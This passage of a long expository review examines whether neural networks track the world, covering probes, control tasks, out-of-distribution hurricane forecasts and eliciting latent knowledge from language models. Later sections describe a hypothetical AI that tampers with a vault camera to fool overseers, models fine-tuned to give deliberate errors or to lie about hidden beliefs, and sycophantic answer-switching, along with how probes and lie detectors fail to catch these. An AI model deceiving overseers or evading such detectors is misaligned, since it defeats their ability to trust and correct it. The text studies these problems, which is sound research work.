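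These results weaken the conclusion that the orbital network had learned nothing about gravity, but Vafa and colleagues were testing how a network behaves when people adapt it to a new task, which is a common way to use one. A network that encodes the force passes the covariation test even if it stops using that information when trained on a task about forces, where the information would help most.

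The scores also depend on the size of the small datasets. In Othello, increasing the number of examples from 10 to 500 lowered the transformer's R-IB from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised its D-IB from 0.36 to 0.85. Increasing the fine-tuning from 10 steps to 500 changed its scores only modestly. A single pair of scores is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many examples the network was fine-tuned on.

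A low score is also evidence only against the world model the tester chose. The Keplerian network would probably do badly on a test for Newton's state variables, although it models orbits in an orderly way. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Testers can try other candidate world models, as Vafa and colleagues did with legal moves, but so far they have to think of each candidate first.

### Hurricanes stronger than any in the training data

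Researchers can avoid fine-tuning by training a network from scratch on incomplete data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet to test whether it could learn from weak tropical cyclones how the strongest ones behave. FourCastNet uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state six hours later, then uses that prediction as input to forecast further ahead.

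The lower the air pressure at the centre of a cyclone, the stronger the storm. Sun and colleagues took weather records from 1979 to 2015 and removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 storms and a quarter of the data. For comparison, they made a set of the same size by removing calmer moments at random. They trained five copies of the network on each set, then tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

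Hurricane Lee, in 2023, was one of these. Its winds increased by 140 kilometres an hour in a day. Networks trained on data that included strong storms predicted this about a day late, but almost all their forecasts brought the pressure below 970 hectopascals, the threshold for Category 5 in these data. Networks trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover, with the pressure staying above 980. The other storms gave similar results. Even when the forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the network predicted that it would weaken towards the range it was trained on. This resembles the caller who reports the seasonal average on a freakishly cold day, and such a forecast would leave people unprepared for a disaster.

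The networks trained without strong storms predicted the storms' paths about as well as the others, probably because large-scale winds steer a cyclone and such winds are not rare. They also scored about the same on global weather, so the usual measures of accuracy did not reveal the problem.

Some knowledge did transfer. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, from the training data and tested the network there. It now predicted that the storms would intensify, in many cases to a pressure well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, it did about as well as a network trained on all the storms. The network applied what it had learned in one ocean to another, even though its inputs implicitly reveal where each storm is and it could have learned that Pacific storms are always weak.

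The training data without strong tropical storms still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these didn't help the network predict strong tropical storms. Storms outside the tropics get their energy in a different way, and their winds are arranged differently around the centre. The network had apparently learned how particular kinds of storm develop, and could apply that knowledge in a new place but not to stronger storms.

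In a real cyclone, above the layer of air near the ground, the force from the pressure difference balances the forces from the wind's curved path and the Earth's rotation. The forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even when the network was trained on all the data, including strong storms. So a network can predict a Category 5 storm fairly well without reproducing the balance of forces inside it.

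Sun and colleagues tested only one weather model, and newer ones are better. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared recent models with the physics-based forecasts of the European weather centre. The best model, FGN, predicted storm locations better for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they compared from 2025, though it still tended to underestimate the strongest winds. It also reproduced the relationship between wind and pressure, with a correlation of −0.83 in its forecasts and −0.88 in the reference data, even though its training scored each variable separately. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this doesn't show FGN has learned a physical mechanism.

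FGN's training data included strong storms, so its success doesn't show whether a model can forecast such storms without training on them, which is what Sun and colleagues tested. Record-breaking weather can provide a similar test. Chalumeau and colleagues cite an April 2026 study in which Zhang and colleagues found that physics-based models still predicted record-breaking extremes better than AI models did.

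## Reading facts about the world from a model's activations

A model that says a five-legged dog has four legs may still have an internal state that tracks the true number. A network that predicts nonsensical forces after fine-tuning may have encoded the correct forces beforehand. In both cases the evidence came from probes. A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to work out the fact. It is harder to show that the network itself worked out the fact, that it uses the result, or that the result tracks the world and not just what people write about it.

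### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model encodes the latitudes of cities. She runs the cities' names through the model and records the activations at one layer. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the layer has only two activations, with these values for three cities:

| City | First activation | Second activation | Latitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
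| Oslo | 3 | 0 | 60 |
| Cairo | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Madrid | 1 | 2 | 40 |

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. The weights 20 and 10 fit all three cities exactly. For Madrid, 20 × 1 + 10 × 2 = 40. The researcher then tests these weights on Rome, which she left out when fitting them. If Rome's activations are 2 and 0.3, the probe predicts a latitude of 43 degrees, close to the true 42. The weights also define a feature direction. The predicted latitude rises fastest when the two activations increase in the proportion 2 to 1, and it stays the same when they change at right angles to that direction.

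Real layers have thousands of activations, and a probe with at least as many weights as training cities can usually fit any latitudes, even random ones. Only the held-out cities show whether it has found anything. The usual method, ridge regression, also discourages large weights. If the matrix A holds the activations, with one row for each city, and Y holds the latitudes, the method chooses the weights W that minimise

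‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

which gives

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY.

The first term is the squared error, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0, fitting the three cities gives weights of 20 and 10. With λ = 1, the weights shrink to about 18.6 and 9.0, and the prediction for Rome falls to about 40. This prediction is slightly worse, but with thousands of noisy activations, smaller weights usually predict new cases better.

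### Maps, dates and colours

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained probes of this kind on Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They used the names of 39,585 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea. For the largest model, the probe predicted the coordinates of held-out places with an R² of 0.911. The R² was 0.835 for the years historical figures died and 0.885 for the release dates of songs, films and books. It was only 0.359 for places within New York City, many of them obscure. More flexible, nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

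The probe could produce a good world map even if the model recorded only which country each place is in. It could learn from its training data where each country lies and put every French town in the middle of France, so the geography would come from the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes without any places from one country and tested them on that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random predictions would score 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out of training. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, which the probe has to convert into ours.

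Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues had found a similar structure for colours earlier, in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021). They placed 330 colour samples, which 51 people had named, in a three-dimensional space where distance corresponds to how different two colours look. A linear map from language models' vectors for the colour words recovered much of this space, although the models had learned only from text.

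*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) re-examined Llama 2 and found that release dates lie along a curve in activation space, which a straight feature direction captures only partly. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) read the coordinates of Manhattan's street intersections from a transformer with an R² of 0.988. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) found horizontal and vertical coordinates in the late layers of a model trained on paths through a grid. It also describes a case where the network grouped locations by the moves they allowed rather than by position, much as the Othello networks grouped boards with the same legal moves.

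Llama 2 could store the latitude of Oslo in its weights during training, but a layout described only in the prompt is harder to recover from a model's activations. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, gave language models descriptions such as "A is left of B, B is above C" and probed for the positions. In English, the best R² was about 0.4 both for relative positions and for where a series of moves ended, and about zero for the direction something faced after a series of turns. Results for arithmetic are also mixed. Kvinge, Coda and colleagues, in *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs*, found that language models store facts such as whether the numbers in a multiplication are divisible by other numbers, but the mathematical structures the researchers recovered tended to be local and not robust.

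### When the probe does the work

A probe can also learn a task from its own training data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies probes that label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Activations usually reveal which word the network is processing, so a probe could memorise that "dog" is a noun even if the network encoded no grammar.

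To find out how easily a probe can memorise, they made up a control task with the same 45 labels, but gave each word in the vocabulary a label at random. "Dog" might have label 17 wherever it appears. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

For the first layer of ELMo, a language model of the time, two probes gave these results:

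| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do equally well on the real task, but the nonlinear one can memorise almost any labels. Its 97.3 per cent accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, though that doesn't prove the probe memorised the real labels.

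Another check is to probe an untrained network. Its weights are random, but its activations still carry information about the input, and a probe can often recover much of it. When Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, a linear probe labelled 96.3 per cent of words correctly, compared with 96.6 per cent for ELMo's second trained layer. The two differed more in selectivity, which was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. This suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising words. In the Manhattan study, an untrained transformer gave an R² of 0.534, so training accounts only for the rise from there to 0.988.

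*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control labels are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. A control is most useful when it tests for a shortcut that the probe might use. For example, the probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying an internal state from a model's chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with early states, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it.

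Memorising individual place names would not help a probe recover a map from Llama 2's activations, because the test names are new. A more likely shortcut is to identify the country each place is in, and leaving a whole country out of the training data tests for that.

### Information that the model does not use

A network can also encode a fact that has no effect on its answers. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases using maps that could not have been in the models' training data.

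In one experiment, researchers assigned unrelated words to the squares of a 4-by-4 or 5-by-5 grid, then gave the model a list of the words visited on a long random walk over it. The prompt never mentioned a grid. As the list went on, the model's vectors for the words shifted until the distances between them resembled the distances on the grid. This happened in three sizes of Gemma 3 and in OLMo 2, all open models, though less clearly in some combinations of model and layout.

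The models then had to continue the walk. When the list began the model's own reply, they reliably chose a neighbour of the last word. When the list was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens between it and the answer, they did poorly, although their vectors matched the grid about equally well either way. Even success in the easier version doesn't prove that they used the grid, since they could have copied a word that had followed the last one earlier in the list.

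A second task did require the grid. After the walk, the model received examples of a rule, such as answering with the word two squares below, and had to apply it to a new word. The new word and its answer were never next to each other in the walk, so the model could not copy the answer. Even on the small grid, accuracy was only about 40 per cent. Some models scored above 75 per cent when the prompt gave each word's coordinates instead of the walk, so the rule was not the main difficulty.

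Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert if a probe could read it but it doesn't affect the response. Another possible explanation is that the map had become less accurate by the point where the model needed it. They found that the vectors for the same words matched the grid less well in the examples of the rule than in the walk. A probe applied only to the walk would have missed this.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason in writing before they answer, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Lepori and colleagues had no access to these models' activations, so they could not probe them to check whether a map was missing.

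The results of An and colleagues also show that a probe's score is a poor guide to a model's answers. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B encoded relative positions about equally well, with an R² of 0.38 and 0.37. But Qwen chose the right answer to 49 per cent of the questions about those positions, and Llama to 4 per cent. Llama scored so far below chance that it probably had trouble with the answer format. The positions were generally easiest to read from the intermediate layers and harder to read towards the final ones, which produce the answer.

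### Maps made from the company of words

A language model trained only on text learns about Oslo from what people wrote, such as passages that mention it together with fjords, snow and Norwegian. If a probe can read Oslo's latitude from the model's activations, those activations may track where the city is or how people write about it. Because writers mostly get locations right, the probe would produce the same map in either case.

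Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove that patterns in the text can be enough. They start with simple word vectors, which a program calculates only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Suppose that for any two places i and j in a region,

P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(d),

where P(i, j) is the probability that the two names occur close together, P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of each name, and C depends only on the distance d between the places. For evenly spaced places, the numbers in the vectors then rise and fall in waves across the map. If the longest waves are the strongest, a linear probe can add up the waves to recover the coordinates. On a two-dimensional map, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√r, where r is the number of components the probe uses.

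The months form a circle in these vectors, in calendar order, even when Karkada and colleagues erase all the counts of one month occurring near another. The circle remains because words such as "ski" tend to occur near December and "beach" near August. The same shapes appear in the activations of large language models, both for months and for American states.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much of Gurnee and Tegmark's result such vectors can reproduce. On the same places, probes on averaged word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama 2. But two towns with the same name get the same averaged word vector. When Barenholtz used vectors for Wikipedia articles, each of which belongs to one place or person, they matched a smaller language model, Pythia-2.8B, on places and the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on years of death.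 The language models beat the word vectors mostly at sorting places into the right country and people into the right century. Within a country or a century, none of the methods ordered places or people well.

The colour result is similar. Abdou and colleagues found that the vectors of the best models explained 76 to 78 per cent of the variation in colour, after they subtracted the vectors' score on a control task. Plain counts of the words that occur near each colour word explained 70 to 72 per cent.

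The maps can still be accurate. People mention neighbouring towns together partly because the towns are neighbours, so word counts carry information about geography too. But reading a latitude from a language model doesn't show that the model has learned more than such counts. The same problem applies to probes for whether a statement is true, because most true statements are also things that people say.

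To separate the two explanations, a tester needs cases where the text doesn't match the world. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków without the training text recording it, a probe on the phrase "the capital of Poland" would presumably still give Warsaw's latitude. A linear probe also gives a latitude for any activations, including those for Atlantis, which has no real location to track.

Another useful test uses places that nobody has described to the model. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, point out that earlier studies mostly covered places likely to be in the training data. They used Airbnb listings to fine-tune models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, leaving out whole areas. Models that received coordinates as text were the best at recalling descriptions from training, but models that received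 them in a continuous code designed to preserve distances did better in the missing areas. Good recall of known places is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has a map that extends beyond them.

### Probing for mirages

A photograph avoids some of these problems, because its contents are not in the training text. In *Mirage Probes*, Daniel Ben-Levi and colleagues tried to detect from a model's activations whether it had used the image it was given. They studied two open vision-language models, Ovis2.5-2B and the much larger Qwen3-32B-VL, using questions on radiology (VQA-RAD), medicine more broadly (MedXpertQA) and academic subjects (MMMU-Pro).

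To train a probe, the researchers needed examples of answers that used the image and answers that did not. Nobody can observe this directly, so they inferred it by running each question with and without the image. They labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like" if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model said it could not answer. They set aside the remaining cases as ambiguous.

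These labels are only a rough guide. They most directly record whether the model would answer the question without an image. Suppose a model guesses "no fracture" without the X-ray, and the X-ray shows no fracture. If the model then looked at the X-ray carefully, it would give the same answer and still be labelled "mirage-like".

A probe might also pick up on the topic of the question or the length of the answer. To prevent this, Ben-Levi and colleagues had another model reword each question four times. When one wording led to a mirage-like answer and another to a non-mirage-like one, they paired the two answers, which had the same image and almost the same question but opposite labels. They trained probes on these pairs and tested them on other questions, with equal numbers of both labels, so that guessing would be right half the time. For comparison, they trained a simple text classifier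 on only the words of the answers. The table gives the accuracy for the residual stream, the main set of activations that each layer passes to the next.

| Questions | Model | Text classifier | Linear probe | Difference probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VQA-RAD | Ovis | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| VQA-RAD | Qwen | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| MMMU-Pro | Ovis | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| MMMU-Pro | Qwen | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
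| MedXpertQA | Ovis | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| MedXpertQA | Qwen | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

The linear probe beats the text classifier in every comparison, and Ben-Levi and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the probe detects more than the wording. The evidence is good for the radiology questions, where the probe leads by 13 points. In two of the other four comparisons, it leads by three points or less. One of these, Ovis on MedXpertQA, had only 18 paired examples for training.

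The difference probe looks far more accurate, but it receives more information. Its input is

activations with the image − activations without the image,

both for the same question. Judging a single answer this way therefore takes a second run without the image, and the labels came from comparing those same two runs. Part of the difference probe's accuracy may come simply from noticing that the model declined to answer in the second run. Anyone who has both runs can see that by reading them.

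The plain linear probe needs only the run with the image, so it better shows what the activations reveal about a single answer. If its 75 per cent accuracy is the same for both labels, its result has a likelihood ratio of 3, which would move even odds to 3 to 1. That is too weak for a doctor to determine whether a model used a particular X-ray.

Ben-Levi and colleagues found no detectable signal in the vision encoder, which processes the image before the language model receives it. The paired examples couldn't produce a signal there, because the encoder receives only the image and both members of a pair have the same one, so its activations can't differ between them.

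They also suggest that there are two kinds of mirage: the model either ignores visual information and answers from patterns in text, or forms a false image internally and answers as if it were real. They think this explains why the probes worked best on radiology, where the wording of the questions gives few clues to the answer. Another model classified 98 per cent of the mirage-like radiology questions as needing the image, compared with 58 per cent for MMMU-Pro and 50 per cent for MedXpertQA. If the other two sets mix both kinds of mirage, a single feature direction would work less well on them.

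Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that this hypothesis is untested. One of their results counts slightly against it. Training separate probes on the questions that needed the image and those that didn't should have made the two kinds easier to detect, but accuracy stayed between 58 and 61 per cent. They reply that the model may not need an image to answer a question that seems to require one. A more direct test would be to train a probe to detect fractures in real X-rays, then apply it when the X-ray is missing. If the model forms a false image of a fracture, the probe should detect a fracture in that case too.

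### What a probe can establish alone

Of the four tests for tracking, a probe by itself can establish only covariation. If it predicts a feature in new cases, the model's activations vary with that feature, at least across the cases tested. Even the caller who recites the seasonal average can pass this kind of test.

A probe can help with the separation test if someone supplies cases where the world differs from the usual report, such as animals with an extra leg. For the route test, the tester has to change the input, for example by swapping the photograph while keeping the question, and check whether the probe's reading changes with it.

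A probe's accuracy can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects, whichever cases or inputs we test it on. A probe reads the activations at one layer, and its accuracy doesn't depend on what happens to them afterwards. If we deleted every later layer, the model could no longer answer anything, but the probe would give the same readings.

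## Telling what is true from what people would say

A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting only what people accept as true. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed this problem sharply in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, by asking how people could get a model to report something it has worked out when nobody can check the answer.

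### The diamond and the camera

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera would show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still appear to show the diamond on its pedestal.

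Christiano and colleagues argue that the part of the system that predicts the video must in some sense know about the tampering, because otherwise it could not predict what the camera shows once it has stopped showing the room. A single correct prediction is weak evidence for this, because a predictor that always predicted an image of the diamond would also be right. The argument is stronger if the predictor is accurate across many kinds of tampering, including ones that leave odd traces in the picture.

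To get at this knowledge, they imagine adding a second output, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on situations simple enough that they can be sure of the answer. This training could produce either of two reporters.

The direct translator converts the predictor's states into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and answers "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The human simulator takes the predicted video, works out what a person watching it would believe, and gives that as its answer, like a caller who sees 9 degrees on the thermometer but says 24 because listeners expect it.

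Both reporters answer "yes" when the diamond is safe in plain view and "no" when a robber visibly carries it off. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person.

### Why more examples don't help

Suppose people label 10,000 videos and get every label right. The direct translator, which reports what the model knows, and the human simulator, which predicts what people would say, then both fit the labels perfectly. A million more videos of the same kind would not help distinguish them, because both reporters would give the same answers. If three of the 10,000 videos instead fool the people labelling them, the direct translator appears to make three errors and the human simulator none, so training favours the human simulator.

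Better labels help only up to a point. A person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera through a software flaw that other people would not think of, and then label the video truthfully. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would get this case wrong, but one that simulates a viewer who checks every flaw a person could think of would get it right. That second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. Christiano and colleagues find a similar limit when AI assistants teach people more about the world, because the reporter could simulate the better-informed people.

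They want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any training strategy that could plausibly produce a bad reporter. They do not claim to know which reporter ordinary training would produce.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that compares two worlds with identical videos. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so the proposal rewards reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. However, a reporter's answers could also differ because the predictor's states differ in some other way between the two worlds.

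### Contrast-Consistent Search

A truth probe, which estimates from a model's activations whether a statement is true, is a simple kind of reporter. It usually learns from human labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train a probe without labels, so that it would have no human judgements to copy. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

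The researchers take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They run both versions through the model and record the activations. From each "Yes" version they subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions, and they do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives a probability that each version is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

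[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The expression in square brackets is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term is small when at least one probability is close to zero, which discourages the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Here are four possible results for the question about cats:

| p⁺ (cats are mammals) | p⁻ (cats are not mammals) | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 |
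| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so the method can sort answers into two groups but can't identify which group is true. For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment of true and false to the groups gave the higher accuracy.

CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions that had wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. In that model, at least,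 the activations still contained correct answers that the output no longer gave.

### What else is consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimise the CCS loss without tracking truth. For any division of questions into two groups, such as those with an even or odd number of letters, a probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for one group and the reverse for the other has zero loss. The proof does not show that training would find such probes.

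Their experiments showed that CCS training often finds something other than the right answer. In one, the task was to tell whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes detected the added word perfectly. In another, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion of the review from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the reviewer's.

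In a subtler version, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the text in question. It explained that she always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies but did well on other topics.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in the film experiment the probe may have detected only whether the prompt used the same word twice, as in "Alice thinks it is positive" followed by "I think it is positive". But they expect better methods to have the same general problem. A language model can predict text better if it represents what different people and political groups believe, and those beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth. The beliefs of someone watching the vault's camera would be another example.

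### Truth and the word "not"

Probes trained with labels have problems too. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on statements about subjects such as animals and cities, using activations from a version of Meta's LLaMA. On scientific facts, which they had left out of the training data, the probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the layer. On negated versions of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37 to 41 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60 per cent. CCS probes did little better than chance, usually because they had learned to detect the negation.

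A probe can do worse than chance. Suppose, for example, that one activation records whether a statement is true, and another records whether its two main words are closely associated.

| Statement | Truth activation | Association activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 |

A probe trained on the two statements without "not" could classify both correctly using either activation. If it uses association, it will misclassify both statements with "not".

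In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) propose an explanation of this kind, and answer the objection by training probes on statements together with their opposites. They used simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, and three sizes of Llama 2. When they plotted the activations of the two larger models, true and false statements formed separate groups. The direction from the false group to the true one sometimes differed between kinds of statement, but less so in larger models. In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another could classify statements about the English meanings of Spanish words as true or false with more than 95 per cent accuracy.

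Marks and Tegmark have good evidence that these probes did not simply detect likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although that makes the sentence false. For negated statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the probability of the text was −0.63. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some such statements, while the truth probes generalised well. But Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they say that they cannot distinguish truth from what is commonly believed.

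*Truth is Universal* also addressed the negation problem, and its classifier separated simple true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that a probe's performance depends heavily on the layer. They used AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round. In layers 4 to 10 of a Llama model, a probe trained on ordinary statements scored close to 0 on negated ones, but by the middle layers it did well on both.

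A model trained on text could acquire a truth direction because true statements tend to occur near other true statements. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues reproduced this in a very small transformer in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025). The transformer first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions of the text that followed. If large models learn in the same way, their truth directions may partly reflect which statements occur in reliable texts. They would then classify an error as true if reliable texts shared it.

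### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Testing whether a probe follows the truth or the model's answer requires a model whose answers are wrong in a known way. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight open models on each of 12 sets of questions. These "quirky" models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In arithmetic, for example, Bob's rule accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so the model should reject 37 + 15 = 62 for Alice and accept it for Bob.

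The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice. In those prompts the correct answer is also the answer that the model learned to give, so a probe could learn to detect either, as the reporter could in the diamond example. They then applied the probes to prompts with Bob, where the two differ. They measured success as

share of the gap recovered = (A − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where A is the probe's AUROC for the correct answers. The floor is the score of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers with Alice.

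The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method's AUROC was 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about three-quarters of the gap. The probes recovered more of the gap in more capable models.

The choice of layer mattered here too, because probes on middle layers usually followed the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe scored nearly as well on its training questions as at the best layer. A tester can apply this rule without knowing any of the right answers for Bob.

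CCS, which was supposed to make labels unnecessary, recovered 54 per cent of the gap in the harder test when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when trained on all the questions. A different method, which looks for unusual patterns in the probes' readings, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. It needed no examples of wrong answers, but it only detects that something is different and does not supply the correct answer.

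This is the clearest evidence that a model's activations can contain the right answer while its output is wrong. But the experiment may be easier than the problem it represents. The researchers taught existing models Bob's errors through restricted changes to the weights, which may have left the earlier processing largely intact. When they allowed all the weights to change, the best method's result in the harder test fell from 76 to 69 per cent.

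Later work found a related ambiguity in models that learn to deceive. When a model complies with a request for the truth, the true answer is also the answer it is supposed to give, so a probe could be following either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends training probes on honest and deceptive contexts together when labelled examples of both exist. If a probe was not trained on both, its wrong answers in a deceptive context do not show that the model has lost track of the truth.

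### New subjects and harder questions

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth probes trained on one set of general-knowledge questions worked on others, but not in specialised fields such as biology. The probes' directions for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, so a probe for one task was often nearly useless for another.

How well a probe transfers depends on the difficulty of the statements as well as their subject. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. The model presumably knows where each city is, but it also has to count. Truth directions for these statements emerged only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts transferred poorly to tasks with several steps. This suggests that such probes would also transfer poorly to the vault,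 where the answer would depend on a long chain of causes.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on the other four. Probes trained on ordinary statements did much worse at detecting sycophancy. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a note from a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. The model sometimes switched to the user's answer, and the probes detected these switches with an AUROC of only about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

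This failure closely resembles the diamond problem, because the model gives the answer a person already believes. When Ying and colleagues included examples of every kind in the training data, a single probe did well on all of them, so a more general truth direction does exist in the model, but the ordinary statements were not enough to find it. The researchers could label the extra examples because they had recorded the model's answer before the user stated an opinion.

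Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, evaluated lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt encouraged the models to lie, detectors worked better on more capable models. But detectors that used activations did much worse on 13 models that researchers had trained to hold hidden beliefs and say the opposite. A judge that read the models' written reasoning did best, with 82 per cent balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers). Part of this advantage came from how the models were chosen, since Cooney had used their written reasoning to confirm what they believed. He concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about a model's beliefs.

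Methods without labels still have the weakness that Farquhar and colleagues found. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) prompted models to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Most methods picked up the statements' political leaning instead. Combining several methods helped only partly.

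### When common belief is wrong

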